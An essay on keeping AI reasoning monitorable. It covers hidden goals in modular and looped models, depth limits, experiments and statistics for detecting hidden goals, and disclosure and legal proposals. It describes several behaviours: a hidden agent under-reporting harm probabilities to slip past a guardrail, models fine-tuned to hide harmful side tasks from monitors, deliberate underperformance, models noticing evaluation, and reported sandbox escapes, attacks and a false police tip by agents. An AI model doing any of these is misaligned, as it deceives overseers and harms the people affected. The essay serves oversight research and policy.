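In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit LawZero released a formal safety case titled "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a mathematical framework for AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The system itself was still under construction in November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

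The main difficulty is that a trained network only approximates the formula, and it might contain a hidden agent like Christiano's "daemon". Forgetting each question afterwards wouldn't remove such an agent, because the weights could store its goal. Rare, small lies could be enough for the agent to get past the guardrail. If the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, the agent could get a forbidden action through by reporting 0.9% instead of 1.1%, and few accuracy tests would catch so small an error.

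The world model has to represent people's goals to predict what they will do, so it can't exclude goals entirely. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's proposal doesn't define the world model's scope, which may include people's social and mental lives. Representing a goal is different from pursuing it, but anyone who inspected the world model for goals would find many harmless representations of them.

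### Whether a second planner or goal can form

All of these hand-built designs assume that a function will stay in the module made for it. Leela Chess Zero gives some reason to doubt this for planning, because its network learned to look ahead even though the program already had a handwritten search. This is probably because the network is trained to predict which moves the search will select, and it can predict them better by doing some looking ahead itself. The built-in planner therefore did not remove the pressure to learn a second one, and may have increased it. LeCun's critic could come under similar pressure, because it has to estimate costs several steps in the future.

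None of the experiments in this section answers the question for goals. Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage of a language, and Ward and colleagues measured cheating without checking the remaining weights for an objective behind it. The experiment with the diamond-and-ghost agent comes closest, since turning off one expert changed what the agent pursued, but its trainers knew both targets in advance and did not look for a third.

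The likelihood of a second goal forming probably depends more on which errors each module learns from than on how engineers divide up the network. If a world model learns only from its prediction errors, reward does not directly change it. But if developers later fine-tune the whole system on results, reward affects every module. Suppose the reward includes something that the built-in cost leaves out, such as speed. Fine-tuning could then train the world model to predict that slow plans will turn out badly, because those predictions lead to more reward. The system would then pursue speed even though nobody had written it into the cost module.

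## Testing whether a constraint works and keeps working

The experiments on modules, loops and depth do not show whether any layout makes hidden goals rarer. Researchers could test this, at least in small models, by training many networks with a constraint and many without it, keeping everything else the same, and looking for hidden goals in both groups.

### From a claim to an experiment

Suppose a developer claims that a language model without internal loops is less likely to acquire a hidden goal than a looped model. A fair test would go like this:

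1. State the target in a form that testers can mark as present or absent, such as "inserts flaws into code when it has reason to think nobody will check".
2. Calculate the opaque serial depth of both designs before training anything. Redwood's NLS depth needs only the design. If the looped model turns out to be no deeper than the plain one, the experiment will test the effect of shared weights, not of extra hidden computation.
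3. Train models that differ only in the loop. They need the same data, optimizer and later training, and the team should put equal effort into tuning each design.
4. Match the models on capability as well as size. A looped model often outperforms a plain one with the same number of weights, and more capable models can do more without writing anyway.
5. Repeat the whole training process with many random seeds.
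6. Examine the networks' internals as well as their behaviour.
7. Repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning, and again with the tools, notes and memory that the model will have in use.

Models with different architectures need the same later training for a fair comparison, because that training can change the result by itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests an extra training stage on three models whose written reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three with no change to the architecture. A team that gave this stage only to its loop-free models could easily attribute the improvement to the architecture by mistake.

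Tools for looking inside a network may also work better on one design than on another. Suppose a hidden goal arises in 10% of models of both designs, but the tools find it in 80% of affected plain models and only 40% of affected looped ones. The team would find hidden goals in 8% of plain models and 4% of looped ones, and might conclude that loops halve the risk. Such a gap could occur in practice, since the Jacobian lens failed at the boundaries between Ouro's passes. To guard against this mistake, the team can train a known goal into some models of each design and measure how often the tools find it.

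Memory can undo a limit that holds for the model on its own. An agent that saves its notes as unreadable vectors can continue a hidden computation from one session to the next, however few layers it has. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adds that agents might share parts of their attention caches. Such sharing could allow worrying hidden communication while adding little depth, so a depth calculation might not reveal it.

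### Trying to defeat the constraint

A model may write out its reasoning because it has to or just because it tends to, and ordinary tests don't show which. Redwood Research therefore suggests pushing models to hide their reasoning. In a test environment such as Linux Arena, testers give the model an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, and see whether it can complete the side task without a monitor detecting it. They start by simply instructing the model to evade the monitor, then search for a better prompt, then fine-tune the model to be better at covert work. Redwood thinks some fine-tuning is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

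A useful way to compare architectures is to measure how much fine-tuning each needs before it can hide the side task. If a few hundred examples teach the looped model to hide it but not the plain one, that is evidence for the plain design. If both learn equally fast, the architecture probably wasn't what kept the reasoning visible.

Redwood also proposes testing with misbehaviour that a company has already found in its own models. Investigators can look for the largest step missing from the model's written reasoning, and check whether a weaker, trusted model notices the problem from the rest. They can then train the misbehaving model to conceal some kinds of misbehaviour and see whether it begins to conceal others.

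For hidden goals, the best test is probably a blind audit like the one Marks and colleagues ran. In Redwood's view, a full explanation covers what the model does, what motive or habit accounts for it, which situations trigger it, and what training produced it. Scoring these separately would be informative because a modular design might, for example, make the trigger easier to find without making the motive any clearer.

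### How many training runs it takes

If a hidden goal arises in a share p of training runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once, a team needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this gives 28.4, so the team needs 29 runs. Rarer goals need many more:

| Share of runs that produce the goal | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
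|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the test never misses a goal. If it detects a goal only half the time it is present, a goal that arises in 10% of runs shows up in 5%, and the team needs 59 runs instead of 29.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate when no run produces a hidden goal. After 30 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate 30 clean runs in a row would happen 5% of the time. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

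Rare outcomes do occur. Only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 white-line agents competently followed colour instead of shape, so a random sample of 29 would have about a 6% chance of including it.

Comparing how often two designs produce hidden goals takes more training runs than finding a hidden goal in one design. Suppose a team trains 30 models of each design and finds three hidden goals among the looped models and none among the plain ones. If loops made no difference, all three would still be in the looped group about 12% of the time. With 60 models of each design and six hidden goals, all in looped models, that probability falls to 1.4%. If the constraint only halves the rate of hidden goals, from 10% to 5%, a team needs more than 400 runs of each design for a good chance of detecting the difference.

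### What this means at frontier cost

Nobody can repeat a frontier training run this many times. If one run cost $1 billion, 29 runs would cost $29 billion, and 60 runs of each of the two designs would cost $120 billion. In practice, a developer trains one final model. By the formula above, one clean run rules out only rates above 95%, so it gives almost no evidence about how often the same process would produce a hidden goal.

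The team can compare the designs on small models instead. If each small model needs a thousandth of the compute, 60 runs of each of the two designs take 12% of the compute of one frontier run. The team then has to assume that the result carries over to the frontier model. Testing at several sizes helps, because a benefit that shrinks steadily as models grow will probably be gone at frontier scale. But a small model may be unable to form the goal in question, and then both designs will look safe.

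Developers can also save compute by pretraining once and repeating only the fine-tuning. These runs aren't independent, since they all start from the same weights. Suppose 10% of pretraining runs produce weights that always lead to a hidden goal after fine-tuning, and the other 90% produce weights that never do. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model 29 times then has a 90% chance of seeing no hidden goal, the same as with a single run. Yang and Park's results on cities suggest that this dependence matters, because their strongest and weakest pretrained models each gave similar results across all fine-tuning seeds.

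For frontier models, claims about what a model has to write down are much easier to check than claims about how often training produces a bad goal. Testers can easily run another thousand prompts on a finished model, so they can measure directly whether it can do a ten-minute task without writing anything down, and whether it can hide a side task after fine-tuning.

### Better prediction, less writing

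Capability is the main confound in these comparisons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much a model can do without writing and how well it can control what it writes, because both can make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over the text. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

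A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token and averaging over the text.

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

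If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the average negative natural log of those probabilities is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that number, about 2.8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's figures show that its base models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, have continued to get better at predicting code kept out of training.

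Models that predict text better plausibly do more unwritten reasoning, because people often work something out and write down only the result. For example, to predict the total at the bottom of a bill, a model has to add up the items within a forward pass. Training that improves prediction therefore also rewards calculation that never appears in the text.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned models can do without written reasoning. The post adds that architectural changes, such as Astra's reported loops, can increase this ability further.

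An architecture can increase a model's unwritten reasoning by making the model a better predictor and by adding room for hidden steps. Suppose a plain model has a no-CoT time horizon of 20 seconds, and a looped model of the same size has a horizon of 40 seconds but also lower perplexity. The team then trains a larger plain model to the same perplexity as the looped one, and its horizon is 32 seconds. Of the 20-second increase, 12 seconds would have come with any equally good predictor, and only the other 8 count against the loop itself.

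Both comparisons are legitimate. The full increase matters to someone deciding whether to add a loop to a model of fixed size, while the smaller figure matters to someone choosing between a looped model and an equally capable plain one.

Redwood Research suggests a similar check for frontier models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Evaluators would calculate the index with and without written reasoning and compare the changes with the historical trend. If past models gained 0.8 points without written reasoning for every point they gained overall, a new design that gained 5 points overall should gain 4 without written reasoning, and a gain of 7 would be a warning. The trend should come from models without loops, because including looped models would shift it towards their results and make them look less unusual than they are.

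### Why a fixed depth limit can weaken

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics problems at 3.5 minutes and found that no-CoT time horizons had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt had also found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved performance, so testers who don't try such tricks may underestimate what a model can do.

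On that trend, the best models would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. The UK institute AISI found a maximum of about 6 minutes among the models it tested before Astra, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Its figure for Astra was about 40 minutes, somewhat above the 30.9 minutes in Astra's system card. The tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but Astra seems far above the earlier trend. The jump coincided with a reported change in architecture and with changes in training, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

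The older trend is a problem for depth limits even without a new architecture. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every nine months grows sixteenfold, from 3.5 minutes to 56, while depth at most doubles. Most of the growth therefore probably comes from models using their existing depth better. The star-graph experiments support this, since those models used far fewer steps than their layers allow.

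Freezing depth at today's level would probably slow the growth of the no-CoT time horizon without stopping it. A limit that forces a model to write out its reasoning for any task longer than four minutes might, a few years later, do so only for tasks longer than an hour. Anyone who relies on a depth limit should therefore measure this horizon for each new model and decide in advance how long a horizon would make the limit inadequate.

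### What released models can't show

Models that companies have already released differ in size, data and training as well as in architecture, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour, such as how often the models cheat on tasks. Comparing released models would be much cheaper than training new ones, but it would not isolate the effect of architecture.

Comparing models from different companies can help a customer decide which agent to trust with a task, but it can't show what any single design choice contributed. If a looped model from one company cheated less often than a plain model from another, the cause could be better training data rather than the loops.

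Cheating also differs from having a hidden goal. A model that cheats openly whenever a task is hard may have no goal beyond passing, while a model with a hidden goal has good reason not to cheat when someone might be testing it. Many models do suspect they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor.

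Published rates can depend heavily on which runs testers count. AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. Switching from one way of counting to the other could easily reverse the ranking of two designs with different refusal rates. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so neither figure describes the product customers use.

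### How a working constraint lapses

A constraint can pass every test and later be broken by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable, and a review of the architecture would not reveal the problem. Developers therefore need automatic checks on the inputs to each reward signal, as well as a rule about the architecture.

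Conditions outside the model change too. In May 2026, AISI warned in its report "Loss of Oversight" that AI systems would probably become harder to oversee without effective action. A follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports from AISI's own tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

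The decline is only partial. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Monitors also caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A constraint may therefore keep working on the longest and hardest tasks after it stops working on shorter ones, so each retest should cover a range of task lengths.

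### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can't run most of these tests, because companies keep their architectures and many of their strongest models secret. Redwood Research proposes that companies report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models. Its definition of near-frontier covers general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily early in research than after they have built a product on it.

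Under the proposal, outside evaluators would verify the reports without having to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluators about false statements. This protects trade secrets and makes the proposal easier to accept. But verification then depends on what employees know and are willing to say, and few of them may know how an attention cache works in every prototype.

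Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability with outside experts about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased depth. They would publish a policy on which designs they regard as risky, what evidence would change their minds, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants them to disclose roughly how much of their research goes into the risky designs.

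*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to disclose results rather than design facts. Its four indicators cover how natural and faithful the written reasoning is, and how well monitoring works, as measured by detection and uplift. It also asks developers to give third parties access to the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed the full set.

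The two kinds of disclosure compensate for each other's weaknesses. A good monitorability score may depend on habits that the next round of training removes, and a low depth doesn't show whether the written reasoning is honest. If a company reports a stable score but a tenfold rise in depth, outsiders would know to trust the score less than before and to ask for harder stress tests.

### Legal duties and competition

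These proposals make disclosure voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can decline. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. They begin with incidents from that year in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a third-party testing environment and hacked several companies.

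After such an incident, investigators must work out what an agent did and why. A company that chose an unreadable design may be unable to tell them, and without a legal duty to keep its models readable, it could even benefit from not knowing. A law would also apply to competitors, so a company that kept its models readable would not lose customers to one that didn't.

It is harder to say what such a law should require. A cap on depth would be easy to state but would need an official way of counting, since the total varies greatly with the type of gate used. It would also become less effective as models learned to do more within the cap. A required monitorability score would adapt better, but companies could train their models to do well on the official test. A duty to disclose depth and test results, and to keep records that investigators can use, would burden companies less and be easier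 to enforce, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building an unreadable model.

Without a law, restraint depends on how much developers would have to give up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, says that the harm to monitoring should count as a significant drawback of latent-reasoning designs, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It suggests that developers might forgo a change that would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much less legible. A larger gain would probably be harder to forgo. For example, Thinking Machines' looped model matched the overall score of an ordinary model with about five times as many active parameters.

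A company can decide not to use loops, but it can't as easily stop lowering perplexity, which is the whole purpose of pretraining. Raschka expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining. draganover asks only that they all publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then at least see how much unwritten reasoning each improvement in perplexity brings, and whether a new architecture adds more of it than better predictions would explain.

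OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how weak voluntary restraint can be. The technology site The Stack reported that Astra's opacity prompted Pachocki, the chief scientist, to publish an essay warning of "unchecked alien intelligence" and calling on laboratories to work together on alignment and monitoring. OpenAI released the model anyway. In the system card, the company promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that it did not explain how it might define that limit. Competitors deciding whether to hold back can't rely on this promise because nobody outside OpenAI could tell when the company had broken it.
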